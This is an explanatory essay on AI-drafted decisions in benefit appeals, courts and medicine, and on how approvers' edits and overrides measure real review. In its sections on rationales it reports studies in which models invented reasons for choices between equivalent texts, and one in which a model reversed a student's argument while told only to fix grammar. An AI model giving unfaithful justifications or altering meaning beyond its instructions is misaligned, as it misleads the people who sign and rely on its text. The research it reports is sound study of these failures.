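Doctors weren't randomly assigned to find a source convincing, so this isn't clean evidence that sources cause the harm. A doctor who already doubts her own answer may read a source more generously. The numbers are also small, though the gap is wide. A draft decision usually cites a statute and a few findings, and a wrong draft may cite a real statute that is barely relevant to the case. Explanations don't necessarily help either. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark study that reviews the earlier trials, Jabbour and colleagues found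 that systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and that visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

Two studies of pathologists, who examine tissue samples, show how much the reported rate of harm depends on what researchers divide by. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above a threshold, and then saw a model's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their judgement to match the model's. The change corrected an error in 29 cases and made a correct judgement wrong in the other 38, or about 7 per cent of all assessments.

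The harm was much rarer in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the model's prediction in 32 of 5,264 observations, and in only 12 did they clearly adopt a wrong one. The model was wrong 120 times, so they clearly adopted 10 per cent of its wrong predictions. An agency with a fairly accurate tool can truthfully report that harmful reliance is rare, but a claimant with a faulty draft needs to know how often approvers accept faulty drafts.

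### Good advice, refused and taken

People also fail to take good advice. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where the model had the right one. *AI Consilium* describes an earlier randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. A rule that made approvers more suspicious of every draft would therefore harm people like Pell whenever the referee is wrong and the draft is right.

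The clearest benefit in a legal setting comes from Los Angeles. When somebody sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, and court staff must check that the papers meet the legal requirements. Staff spend about four minutes on each file, which averages about 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented it, and that in another 10 per cent the court should have awarded less.

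They then trained 66 law students to do the review and gave them up to ten minutes per case. Half had an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that marked each requirement as satisfied or not and quoted the relevant lines from the file. Averaged over the seven requirements, students were right 88 per cent of the time alone and 94 per cent with the assistant, which by itself scored 93 per cent. Students with the assistant were also 26 per cent faster. In the 18 reviews where the creditor had asked for too much, the share who noticed rose from 61 to 94 per cent with the assistant. Students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes, though they accepted some that students without it had avoided.

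This result is easier to apply to officials than the medical ones, but the task suits a machine unusually well. To tell whether the last payment was less than four years before the lawsuit, the machine only has to find two dates, and a reviewer can check its answer in seconds against a quotation from the right page. A reviewer could not check in the same way whether Pell deliberately disregarded his employer's interests. The existing review was also easy to improve on. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had refused none on these grounds, although six had defects that should have blocked judgment.

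Summaries may help readers less than quotations do. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2024) in which 206 law students read legal complaints with AI highlighting or AI summaries. Highlighting, which leaves the original text in front of the reader, saved 30 per cent of the time with no measured loss of quality. The summaries alone saved no time and didn't improve the work.

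### What officials and judges have done

The main experiment with civil servants is Dutch. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports two studies with members of the public (605 and 904 people) and a third with 1,345 civil servants. The studies compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert, when other information contradicted it. People did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in any of the three studies.

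The researchers report this as finding no automation bias, but it means only that labeling the advice "algorithm" did not make it more influential. The advice itself may still have influenced people a good deal, as a senior colleague's note would.

In the second study, members of the public followed the advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers call this selective adherence. They didn't find it among the civil servants, whom they surveyed shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, using a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, selective adherence could return as memories fade. It would be hard to spot from override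 rates alone, because approvers could reverse 5 per cent of drafts overall while checking draft refusals much less closely for some groups than for others.

Criminal judges have worked with algorithmic advice for longer than most officials, in the form of scores that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending or missing a hearing. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on such aids, concludes that they have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that much remains unknown about how judges respond to them. A score is easier to set aside than a draft, though, because a judge who disagrees with a score can ignore it and write her ruling as usual, without having to replace any text.

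In the largest trial of language models with judges, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026, *Courts of Tomorrow*) randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, a chatbot linked to Pakistani law, and training on how to use it. The second received the chatbot and a general technology course, and the third received only the course. Districts with more judges in the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3 per cent. Appeals fell slightly, and judges with the chatbot submitted opinions containing more text that a detector classed as machine-written.

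The appeals data are encouraging, because a large increase in bad rulings would probably have shown up there. But better-written rulings might also reduce appeals by discouraging losing parties from challenging rulings that are no more correct than before. The court records cover whole districts, so they can't show whether a machine draft changed the outcome of a particular case. Training steered judges towards using AI to improve and summarise text, and away from asking it open-ended legal questions, where a wrong answer is harder to catch.

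### Editing somebody else's text

An approver who is free to rewrite a draft may still end up close to it. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2024), six cancer doctors answered invented patient messages, first unaided and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. The median length was 34 words for the unaided replies, 169 for the drafts and 160 for the edited replies. The edited replies were also closer in content to the drafts than to the unaided replies.

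The study was small, with six doctors and no real patients, and the longer replies may well have been better. But it shows that the draft largely determined what kind of reply the doctors gave, even though they could change every word. Similarly, a referee who would have written two sentences on why she believed Pell may keep the draft's four paragraphs about the handbook and insert her two sentences among them.

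Writing with a model can also change what the writer thinks. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an assistant set up to suggest text for one side. Those who used it were more likely to argue for that side, and their answers in a later survey shifted the same way. The effect may be weaker for a referee, who cares more about her rulings than most people care about that question and has a file that can contradict the draft. But if editing a rationale makes her more convinced by it, asking her afterwards whether she agrees is a weak check on the draft.

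### Pressure and accountability at work

Officials differ from the participants in these experiments in ways that could make a draft influence them more or less. An experienced referee knows the law better than a law student, which should help her catch a wrong section number but won't help with a screenshot she hasn't seen. She also knows that the decision affects a real person and has her name on it, which should make her more careful than a doctor with a fictional patient. In Nevada, however, she knows that disagreeing with the draft leads to an inquiry.

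Time pressure is likely to make matters worse. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the rate at which specialists abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong one stayed at about 7 per cent under time pressure, but their errors seemed to get larger. The researchers had too little data to test this formally.

Errors are also rarer in daily work than in most experiments. A doctor who gets faulty advice in three of six experimental cases has a good chance of becoming suspicious, but a referee whose drafts are nearly always sound has much less reason to doubt them.

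### After six months of drafts

Most of these experiments lasted one session, so they measure how people respond to a tool that is new to them. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found only 51 that dealt with changes in behaviour over time. They separate four effects. In the invented figures below, referees who never had the tool decide 90 per cent of appeals correctly after six months.

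| Effect | What it compares after six months | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Using the tool for the first time, with never having had it | 94 − 90 = +4 |
| Habituation | Having used it all along, with using it for the first time | 88 − 94 = −6 |
| Global | Having used it all along, with never having had it | 88 − 90 = −2 |
| Skilling | Losing it after six months, with never having had it | 87 − 90 = −3 |

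The global effect is the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. A one-session experiment in this office would show a gain of about four points, so the agency would buy the tool, and its decisions would be worse by the summer.

Habituation can also be positive. Referees might learn which kinds of draft tend to be wrong and check those more carefully. But they might instead see a few bad drafts early on and then ignore good ones. The outcome depends partly on feedback. A doctor may see a misdiagnosed patient again, but a referee who wrongly denies benefits hears about it only if the claimant appeals further and wins. That makes it harder for her to learn when to distrust the draft.

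There is some evidence in medicine that using AI may weaken doctors' own skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors in Poland performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28 to 22 per cent. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop. Wang and Baiocchi describe the evidence on deskilling as nascent.

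A longer trial doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In a common design, chance decides case by case whether the participant sees the recommendation, so nobody gets fully used to it. Wang and Baiocchi work out the resulting error for a simple model in which people agree with the tool more often the more they have used it. In a long trial, the estimate of the tool's average effect on accuracy is off by

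−(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β

where p is the share of cases with a recommendation, μ is the share of recommendations that are right, and β is how much full habituation raises the probability of agreeing. If p is 0.5, μ is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the error is −0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.08, or minus 8 percentage points.

The minus sign means that the trial understates how useful the tool would be in permanent use. This can happen in a model of automation bias because nine in ten recommendations are right, so agreeing more often raises average accuracy. But it also makes people 20 percentage points less likely to reject a wrong recommendation. An agency that tracked only overall accuracy would see an improvement while its staff caught a smaller share of the tool's errors. The model exaggerates this because, in it, people become equally keen to agree with good and bad recommendations. It also covers only simple yes-or-no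 recommendations from a tool that doesn't change. Wang and Baiocchi say that language models fall outside that scope, although the same ideas apply to them.

They propose a trial in which some people always have the tool, some never do, and the rest start or stop at staggered dates. An agency could run one during a gradual rollout. In their simulations of automation bias, this design became more accurate than the case-by-case one at about 175 participants when habituation was strong (β of 0.2) and at nearly 3,700 when it was weak (β of 0.05). Even 175 is probably more approvers than most state appeals offices employ, so several states would have to run the trial together.

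## What is lost when the model writes the reasons?

Suppose Pell's referee would have denied him benefits with or without the draft. Then the draft didn't change the outcome, and an experiment that measured only outcomes would show no problem. But she has still signed several paragraphs of reasons that she didn't work out herself. Whether that matters depends on what the reasons are for.

### What written reasons are for

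Reasons let the losing party see why he lost. If Pell learns that the referee didn't believe he had sent a text, he can appeal with the screenshot. If the letter mentions only the handbook, he may spend his appeal arguing about phone calls. Reasons also let a court check how the referee reached the decision, not just whether the evidence could support it.

The third purpose is to make the decider test her own conclusion. In *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) describe the usual expectation that judges deliberate more and follow the law more closely when they have to write their reasons and answer for them. They also note that judges decide many cases without detailed reasons, or without any. *Embracing the Writing-Centered Legal Process*, an article in the Iowa Law Review, contrasts systems built on written opinions with the English oral tradition, in which litigants hold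 judges to account by watching them reason in open court. A caseworker who decides from a file has no courtroom, so her written reasons have to both test her conclusion and let others hold her to account.

A machine-written rationale can serve the claimant and the court well, but only if it gives the referee's actual reasons. It may be clearer than what a tired referee would write, and answer more of Pell's points. But if she disbelieved Pell's testimony and signed a draft that relied on the handbook, he and the court will be examining reasons that played no part in her decision.

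### Writing as a test

The argument that the decider herself loses something has three steps:

1. Some outcomes fail when an official tries to justify them. A referee starts to write that Pell deliberately disregarded his employer's interests, looks for the evidence, finds the screenshot and changes her mind. American judges say that such an opinion "won't write".
2. A model can write a fluent justification for either outcome.
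3. So when a model has written the rationale, its quality no longer shows that the outcome survived an attempt to justify it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a referee's first impression is wrong in 100 of 1,000 appeals. When she writes the reasons herself, she gets stuck on half of the wrong outcomes and 2 per cent of the right ones. When the model writes them, it gets stuck on only 3 per cent of the wrong outcomes and 1 per cent of the right ones.

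| Who writes the reasons | Wrong outcomes with a good rationale | Right outcomes with a good rationale | Chance that a well-reasoned outcome is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referee | 50 | 882 | 94.6% |
| Model | 97 | 891 | 90.2% |

Before reading anything, a court would put the chance that an outcome is right at 90 per cent. A good rationale written by the referee raises that to nearly 95 per cent, but one written by the model barely changes it. The claimants lose more than the court does. If the referee always reconsiders and reaches the right outcome when she gets stuck writing the reasons, 47 more people receive a wrong decision when the model writes them instead.

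Nearly all of this loss depends on the assumption that writing the reasons exposes half of the wrong outcomes. If it exposed only 5 per cent of them, almost nothing would be lost by having the model draft the reasons.

### Does writing expose bad decisions?

Many judges are sure that writing out their reasons improves their decisions. In *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*, Oldfather (2008) found that earlier commentators had uniformly assumed this, and he questioned whether it is always true. A referee may rightly sense from the way Pell answers questions that he is honest, but find this hard to put into words, whereas "he broke the handbook rule" is easy to write. Having to give reasons would then push her towards the wrong outcome.

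The best evidence comes from experiments on serving judges in China. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, gave judges a case with a detail meant to make them dislike the defendant. Those who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by it than those who decided straight away. But a forced period of deliberation had a similar effect, so much of the benefit may come from the extra time rather than the writing. If so, agencies could keep much of that benefit by adding a pause, which is easy to do in a system that drafts with AI.

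In Liu's third experiment, delegating the writing of reasons, much as judges might to a law clerk, reinforced the judges' biases. This arrangement is the most like an AI draft, and the result is worse than the argument above predicts. If an approver merely missed a chance to correct herself, she would be no more biased than before. Perhaps a judge who knows that someone else will find the reasons feels freer to follow her first reaction. But the experiments concerned dislike of a defendant rather than an overlooked screenshot, and nobody seems to have repeated them with a language model as the writer.

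Writing reasons also does not reliably stop bias in a judge who has already made up her mind. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, also tested serving Chinese judges and found that they used various legal techniques to justify decisions that improper factors had influenced. This is consistent with Liu's first experiment if the order of writing and deciding matters, because the judges in that experiment wrote before they decided, when they could still easily change their minds.

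This is a problem for judges such as Birss and Rodriguez, who decide first and then let the model write. Deciding first is a sensible protection against anchoring, but they reach their decisions without having tried to write down any of the reasons.

### Can a model justify either outcome?

Models can supply reasons even when there is nothing to explain. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked five small models which of two summaries of a document was better, and why. In most of the tests, the summaries were paraphrases with the same content, so the right answer was a tie, which the instructions allowed. The models almost always picked a winner anyway and explained the choice.

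The researchers then added labels naming the type of software behind each summary, and sometimes swapped the labels. The explanations changed a good deal even when the verdict stayed the same. After learning that the labels had been swapped, the models changed their verdict in 76 to 85 per cent of cases, although neither summary had changed.

Asking the models to work through accuracy, completeness and other criteria before choosing hardly reduced these reversals, and it made the models more easily swayed by padding and confident wording. Reversals fell much further when the models first had to quote evidence on each criterion and then score the summaries from those notes alone, without being able to edit them. Verdicts changed in only 5 to 22 per cent of cases, and the models recognised 82 to 94 per cent of the ties. An agency could copy this by having its template collect quotations from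 the file before the model proposes an outcome.

Tapwal and colleagues gave no confidence intervals, and they tested summaries rather than legal cases. Larger models would probably notice more of the ties. They would probably also argue better for whichever side they were told to support, as o1's slanted summaries of the Swiss rulings already suggest.

A referee might try to keep the test by writing the reasons herself and asking a model only to tidy them, which is safer, but the model may still change what she meant. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models sometimes changed the argument. One student wrote that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for the cars. Claude Haiku reversed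 the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready and dropped the "perhaps". In a decision denying benefits, a similar edit could replace the reason for the denial with a reason to grant them.

Another part of the study suggests that an approver can be content with a rationale that doesn't express her view. In it, 55 people could use GPT-4o-mini to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 45 could not. Those who relied on it heavily said the essay was less in their own voice, and their essays were more often neutral, but they were about as satisfied as people who had written alone. Participants with access chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have differed from the others to begin with.

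### Reviewers who signed a machine's reasons

In academic peer review, people submit machine-written reasons as their own on a large scale. Reviewers for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, score each paper and explain the score in writing. The conference forbids them to generate reviews with AI, and senior researchers can see who submitted each one. Even so, detection software classed 21 per cent of the 75,000 reviews for the 2026 conference as almost fully machine-written.

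Abdulhai and colleagues compared the reviews of about 9,000 papers that each had one human and one machine-written review. Because both reviews covered the same paper, differences between papers can't explain the results. The average score was 4.43 in the machine-written reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. They call this gap "a full point" in the abstract and 10 per cent in the results section, but the averages differ by 0.3 points, or about 7 per cent.

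The reasons changed more than the scores did:

| Criterion | Who raised it more often | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a weakness | Human reviewers | 58% |
| Clarity, as a strength | Human reviewers | 32% |
| Relevance of the research | Human reviewers | 32% |
| Reproducibility | Machine-written reviews | 136% |
| Scalability | Machine-written reviews | 84% |

Some of this may be an improvement, since human reviewers may neglect reproducibility because checking it is tedious. But the conference never decided to give clarity less weight. If thousands of reviewers each accept a plausible model-written review, the standard for judging papers changes anyway. The same could happen to a legal test such as misconduct if a model's drafts focus on written rules and include little about what the worker intended.

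The comparison has weak points. The detection software makes mistakes, another model sorted the criteria, and reviewers who break the rule may differ in other ways from those who follow it. A reviewer who hasn't read the paper might be generous with or without a model. It is unclear how many reviewers chose a score first and asked the model only for the supporting text.

### A judge compares the drafts with his own

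Rodriguez, the Texas judge, has tried an experiment that courts need, though on only one case. *Judging AI* (Rodriguez, 2025) describes a trial over a 2021 state election law, with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. His chambers had loaded the testimony, exhibits, briefs and earlier orders into Merlin, a document search platform that then ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After publishing findings that he and his staff had written in the usual way, he asked the model to draft its own on one issue, without showing it his ruling: whether limits on paid canvassing in the presence of mail-in ballots violated free speech.

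His first prompt asked for both facts and law. The model wrote 1,685 summaries of the documents and then a 12-page answer based on those summaries. Only two or three pages were relevant. The rest dealt with other parts of the law and with parties who weren't challenging the canvassing limits, including some no longer in the case. The draft listed general grounds for standing (having enough at stake to sue) but didn't establish which plaintiffs could challenge those limits.

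The draft applied the same legal standard as Rodriguez. He suspects that the model picked it because the plaintiffs, who argued for it, had filed more briefs. If he is right, the model chose the correct standard for a reason unrelated to law, and a reader could not have known this from the draft.

On the second attempt, he asked only for findings of fact, named the parties to cover and set out five headings. He found the ten-page result impressive. It gave accurate, specific examples, such as a group that had cancelled candidate forums and an official who couldn't say how close a canvasser had to be for a conversation to count as in person.

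But under one heading, Rodriguez asked for conclusions "showing how Section 7.04 has limited the plaintiff organizations' free speech". He acknowledges that he had to build some judgements about the case into the prompt. The article reports no matching request for findings that the law had done little to limit speech. If the model had drafted those equally well, the quality of the second draft would not be evidence of who should win. The experiment does show that a model from 2024 could draft useful findings once a judge who knew the case had told it what to look for.

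Rodriguez thought an intern's summary of one witness would have been more useful in an opinion than the model's broader one. The intern recorded that curbside voting could take 45 minutes or more. The model's summary left that out, although its database held all the trial testimony and the case was about burdens on voters. Rodriguez doesn't say how long either draft took, but the model needed only seconds to summarise how curbside voting works. He cites a usual rate of one hour for a person to summarise 25 pages of testimony, which would mean 200 hours for this transcript, and says his staff were much slower.

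He concluded that the tools of the time could not produce opinions or substantive orders, and said he did not use them to draft anything he filed. His later remarks to Wu suggest that he has become more willing to use them for drafting, at least in familiar areas of law. He also pointed out that even before AI, a lazy judge could copy the winning side's brief.

### Borrowed findings in Bessemer City

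The US Supreme Court has dealt with that kind of copying. In 1975, eight people applied to be recreation director of Bessemer City, North Carolina. The only woman, a 39-year-old schoolteacher named Anderson, lost to a 24-year-old man who had recently graduated. She sued for sex discrimination. After a two-day trial, the judge issued a short memorandum explaining why she had won and asked her lawyers to write detailed findings for him.

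The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, had long condemned this practice. In *Holsey v. Armour Co* (1982), it had sent a case back because it could not properly assess findings that came almost unchanged from the winning side. It then examined Anderson's case with special care because of how the judge had prepared his opinion, and reversed her win.

The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's decision. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), Justice White agreed that copying was a bad habit, especially when the findings were bare conclusions with no references to the evidence, and that lawyers who know they have won may exaggerate. But he wrote that even findings a judge adopts word for word "are those of the court", and an appeals court may overturn them only if they are clearly erroneous. Under that standard, if the evidence permits two views, the trial judge's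 choice between them stands.

White defended this deference partly by arguing that trial judges become expert at finding facts, and that repeating their work on appeal would take a lot of effort and add little accuracy. That makes sense if the trial judge did the work the first time. But if she adopted someone else's findings without reading them, the appeals court is deferring to findings made without her expertise.

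In Anderson's case, White saw no reason to doubt that the final version represented the judge's own conclusions. The judge had set out the essential findings in a memorandum before Anderson's lawyers drafted anything, the city had objected to their draft at length, and the judge's final version differed considerably from that draft in organisation and content.

In Pell's appeal, the referee writes no memorandum before the model drafts, neither side sees the draft, and she may sign it unchanged. She also has no warning of which way the draft might lean, whereas Anderson's judge knew that the proposed findings came from the winner's lawyers and would favor their client.

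### Clerks, stock paragraphs and counter-arguments

One objection is that clerks already draft many opinions, which is the starting point of *Law Clerks*, Dane's (2020) essay on the nature of the judge's job. But a clerk still tries to justify the outcome, and a good clerk who can't do so tells the judge. An agency could instruct a model to do the same, then test it by assigning it wrong outcomes in closed cases and counting how often it reports a problem. Without such a test, there is little reason to assume that the model will report one. Liu's third experiment also suggests that delegation to clerks was never as harmless as its defenders suppose.

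Many officials already build their letters from standard paragraphs, so a model would replace little of their own writing. That is a strong reason to doubt that much is lost in routine cases. If a claimant filed his appeal three weeks late and gave no excuse, drafting the reasons would not reveal a hidden difficulty. The loss is mainly in cases like Pell's, where the outcome depends on a judgement about intent. A stock paragraph that doesn't fit such a case tends to look wrong, because it mentions a warning the worker never received or leaves out the hospital. A model adapts the paragraph to the facts, which makes the letter better for Pell to read but removes a sign that nobody thought about his case.

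The most persuasive defence of machine drafts is that they can include arguments a tired official would miss. For example, a draft might include the argument that texting a supervisor is evidence against deliberate disregard, even if the handbook required a call. That could correct more wrong decisions than the referee's own writing would. But if the model has already proposed a denial, its draft may mention the text message only alongside reasons to discount it, so the referee would do better to ask for the strongest rationale on each side. If she first writes a few sentences of her own, as Anderson's judge did, she can also compare the model's rationales with hers.

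## How often do approvers change the drafts?

In Anderson's case, the Supreme Court trusted the findings partly because the judge's final version differed so much from the draft by Anderson's lawyers. An agency that drafts with a model can easily measure that difference for every decision, because its system holds both the draft and the signed text. But the measurement doesn't prove that people are reading carefully, since a referee can change a great deal of a draft without noticing what is wrong with it.

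### What an agency can count

| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Use rate | Available drafts that approvers start from | Ignores what they do to the text afterwards |
| Edit rate, by draft | Drafts with any change at all | Treats a comma like a reversed finding |
| Edit rate, by word | Words added, deleted or replaced | Gives every word the same weight |
| Override rate | Draft decisions whose outcome the approver reverses | Includes reversals of correct drafts |
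| Time | Minutes between opening the draft and signing it | Includes time spent on other things |
| Error detection rate | Material errors that approvers find and correct | Somebody has to find the errors they missed |

The edit rate by word usually depends on edit distance, the smallest number of word additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Suppose the draft in Pell's appeal contains the sentence "The claimant failed to notify his employer", and the referee changes it to "The claimant texted his employer". She replaced "failed" with "texted" and deleted "to" and "notify", so the edit distance is 3. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a study of clinic notes, uses a software vendor's formula that divides the number of edits by the number of words in the final text. For the sentence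 in Pell's appeal, that gives 3/5, or 60 per cent.

If she had written "Mr Pell did not tell the hotel" instead, all seven words would be different and the edit rate would be 100 per cent, but Pell would still lose. Deleting "not" from "The claimant did not text his supervisor" would change only about 0.1 per cent of an 800-word decision, but it could win him the appeal.

The formula can also produce rates above 100 per cent. If a referee cuts a 200-word draft to 50 words, the 150 deletions are divided by the 50 words that remain, which gives a rate of 300 per cent. Two agencies that calculate word edit rates differently could therefore report different figures even if their referees make the same edits.

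### Three approvers with 1,000 drafts each

Suppose three approvers each receive 1,000 drafts, of which 90 contain one material error each.

| | Approver A | Approver B | Approver C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts edited | 600 | 80 | 80 |
| Errors fixed | 20 | 72 | 6 |
| Edit rate, by draft | 60% | 8% | 8% |
| Error detection rate | 22% | 80% | 7% |
| Errors signed | 70 | 18 | 84 |

A rewrites the opening of most drafts because she likes her decisions to sound a certain way, but she rarely opens the case file. B checks the facts and leaves clumsy sentences alone. A signs nearly four times as many errors as B, yet a manager who looked only at edit rates would praise A and worry about B. A would also meet the minimum amount of editing that some police software can be set to require. The manager also couldn't tell B from C, who reads almost nothing and fixes the occasional typo.

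The edit rate limits the error detection rate, because nobody can fix an error without editing the draft. If each faulty draft contains one error, the detection rate can be at most the edit rate divided by the share of drafts with errors. For B and C, this limit is 8/9, or 89 per cent. B's detection rate is close to the limit, while C's is far below it.

An override rate well below a tool's known error rate proves that wrong decisions are getting through. If 10 per cent of Nevada's drafts proposed the wrong outcome, the most that the contract allowed, and referees reversed 3 per cent of drafts, they would have caught only 30 per cent of the wrong outcomes even if every reversal was right. A high override rate doesn't prove that referees are catching the errors, because they may be reversing drafts that were right.

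To measure how well a referee detects errors, an agency needs someone else to look for them too, such as an independent reviewer who checks a sample of drafts against their files without seeing what the referee changed. If the reviewer finds 45 material errors and the referee had corrected 18 of them, her estimated detection rate is 18/45, or 40 per cent. The estimate is sound even if the reviewer misses some errors, provided that those he finds were no easier for the referee to spot than the rest. In practice both will tend to miss facts that a draft leaves out, so the true rate is probably lower than 40 per cent.

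### What agencies and courts have reported

The official figures described so far mostly measure how well the tools perform. For example, the Home Office's failure rate for summaries comes from specialists who checked them. Caseworkers don't sign the summaries, so an edit rate would not be very useful. It would be more useful to measure how often a caseworker's decision repeats an error that was in the summary but not in the transcript.

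Nevada should be able to calculate easily how often referees override the drafts, because its agency looks into cases where they disagree. In September 2026 Senator Neal was still asking how many errors had got past the referees, which the agency could learn only by rechecking cases where they had agreed with the draft. In Brazil and China, the courts' lists of what their systems can draft don't show how much of the text judges keep. Allstate's assurance that staff check AI-written emails doesn't show how much of the text they keep either.

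American judges who draft with AI could measure in an afternoon how much they change the drafts. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) describes Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California who uses AI for first drafts of orders. In the same article, Judge Rodriguez estimated that AI could have cut the work on his findings in the election case from ten months to two, including time to check the draft. This is one judge's estimate of the time saved, and it doesn't include how much of the draft he would have had to change.

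The best measurements of editing come from medicine, where hospitals have logged what staff do with thousands of drafts.

### Replies to patients

Many American patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and since 2023 some hospitals have had GPT-4 draft the replies. A staff member sees the draft with the patient's message and can click "start with draft" or "start blank reply". Researchers at Stanford counted a click on "start with draft" as using the draft, even if the doctor then deleted every word.

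Use of AI-drafted replies to patient messages has been low. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 Stanford clinicians for five weeks. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) studied nine clinics in Colorado, and *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the computer logs of 75 staff in New York. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including one by Afshar and colleagues that also measured editing.

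| Study | Period | Use rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | July to August 2023 | 20% |
| Colorado | September 2023 to March 2024 | 12% |
| New York | October 2023 to August 2024 | 19.4% |
| Afshar and colleagues | Published 2024 | 17.5%, and 35.8% in a follow-up that added nurses |

These percentages are calculated in different ways. Stanford's 20 per cent is the average of the clinicians' individual rates, so someone who answered five messages counts as much as someone who answered 300. The average clinician sent 59 replies with a draft available and used 8.6 of the drafts, which is between 14 and 15 per cent. The Colorado figure is a share of all the drafts the model generated. In New York, the model drafted a reply to every message, including the 80 per cent that staff never answered. If the 19.4 per cent refers only to answered messages, as seems likely, staff used about 4 per cent of all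 the drafts.

Use also varied by job. At Stanford, pharmacists in primary care used 44 per cent of their drafts and nurses there used 11 per cent, though there were only eight pharmacists and four nurses. In Colorado, 11 of 12 nurses felt the tool let them reply faster, compared with 20 of 43 doctors and other senior clinicians. English and colleagues suggest that senior clinicians may get more complex messages, which are harder for a model to answer.

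Staff who started from a draft usually changed it. In Afshar's study, only 2.6 per cent of drafts were used with minimal edits or none. If that is a share of all drafts, about 15 per cent of the drafts staff used went out unchanged or nearly unchanged. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) included 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and found low adoption in live pilots and a near-universal need for edits.

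### What the doctors changed

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) shows drafts beside the replies that doctors at the University of California San Diego sent. In one example, a patient had written about a sore elbow, and the draft suggested that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The doctor kept the opening sentence about the patient's knee and rewrote the rest, explaining that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury and that an examination should come first.

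In another case, the draft included an offer to prescribe a particular dose of a drug. The doctor kept the good wishes for the patient's holiday but replaced the offer with a question about side effects. The doctor also changed a promise to review the patient's records into a statement of what the review had found. An agency would hope for similar edits from a referee, because they correct the substance and leave harmless sentences alone.

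By default, each message said that the named doctor had reviewed and edited it. If a doctor sent a draft unedited and didn't remove that statement, the message would falsely say she had edited it. Colorado's messages had similar wording. Agencies that add a standard line about human review to their letters should check whether it can be false in the same way.

### Longer reading, no faster replies

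Tai-Seale and colleagues also measured time, with a better design than most studies. They randomly gave 25 volunteers the drafts at once and 27 others three weeks later, and compared both groups with 70 doctors who had no drafts. With the drafts, doctors spent 21.8 per cent longer reading before they began a reply (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 41). Writing time fell by 5.9 per cent, which could easily be due to chance, and the replies were 17.9 per cent longer.

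In the group that started at once, median reading time rose by only five seconds, from 26 to 31. That is enough to read about 20 words, but the two drafts described above had 103 and 160. Some messages had no draft, which pulls the median down, and doctors presumably read more carefully once they began to edit. Still, they seem to have decided whether to use a draft after little more than a glance.

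Garcia and colleagues found no significant change in time either, but the Stanford clinicians' rating of the task's mental load fell from 61 to 47 on a scale of 0 to 100, and they reported less exhaustion. Fewer than half of them answered both surveys, and the study had no control group, so part of the improvement may be enthusiasm for a new tool. Feeling less burdened is still a benefit, and it may also explain why staff believe that drafts save time when the logs show no saving. An agency that asks referees whether the tool saves them time may therefore get sincere but mistaken answers.

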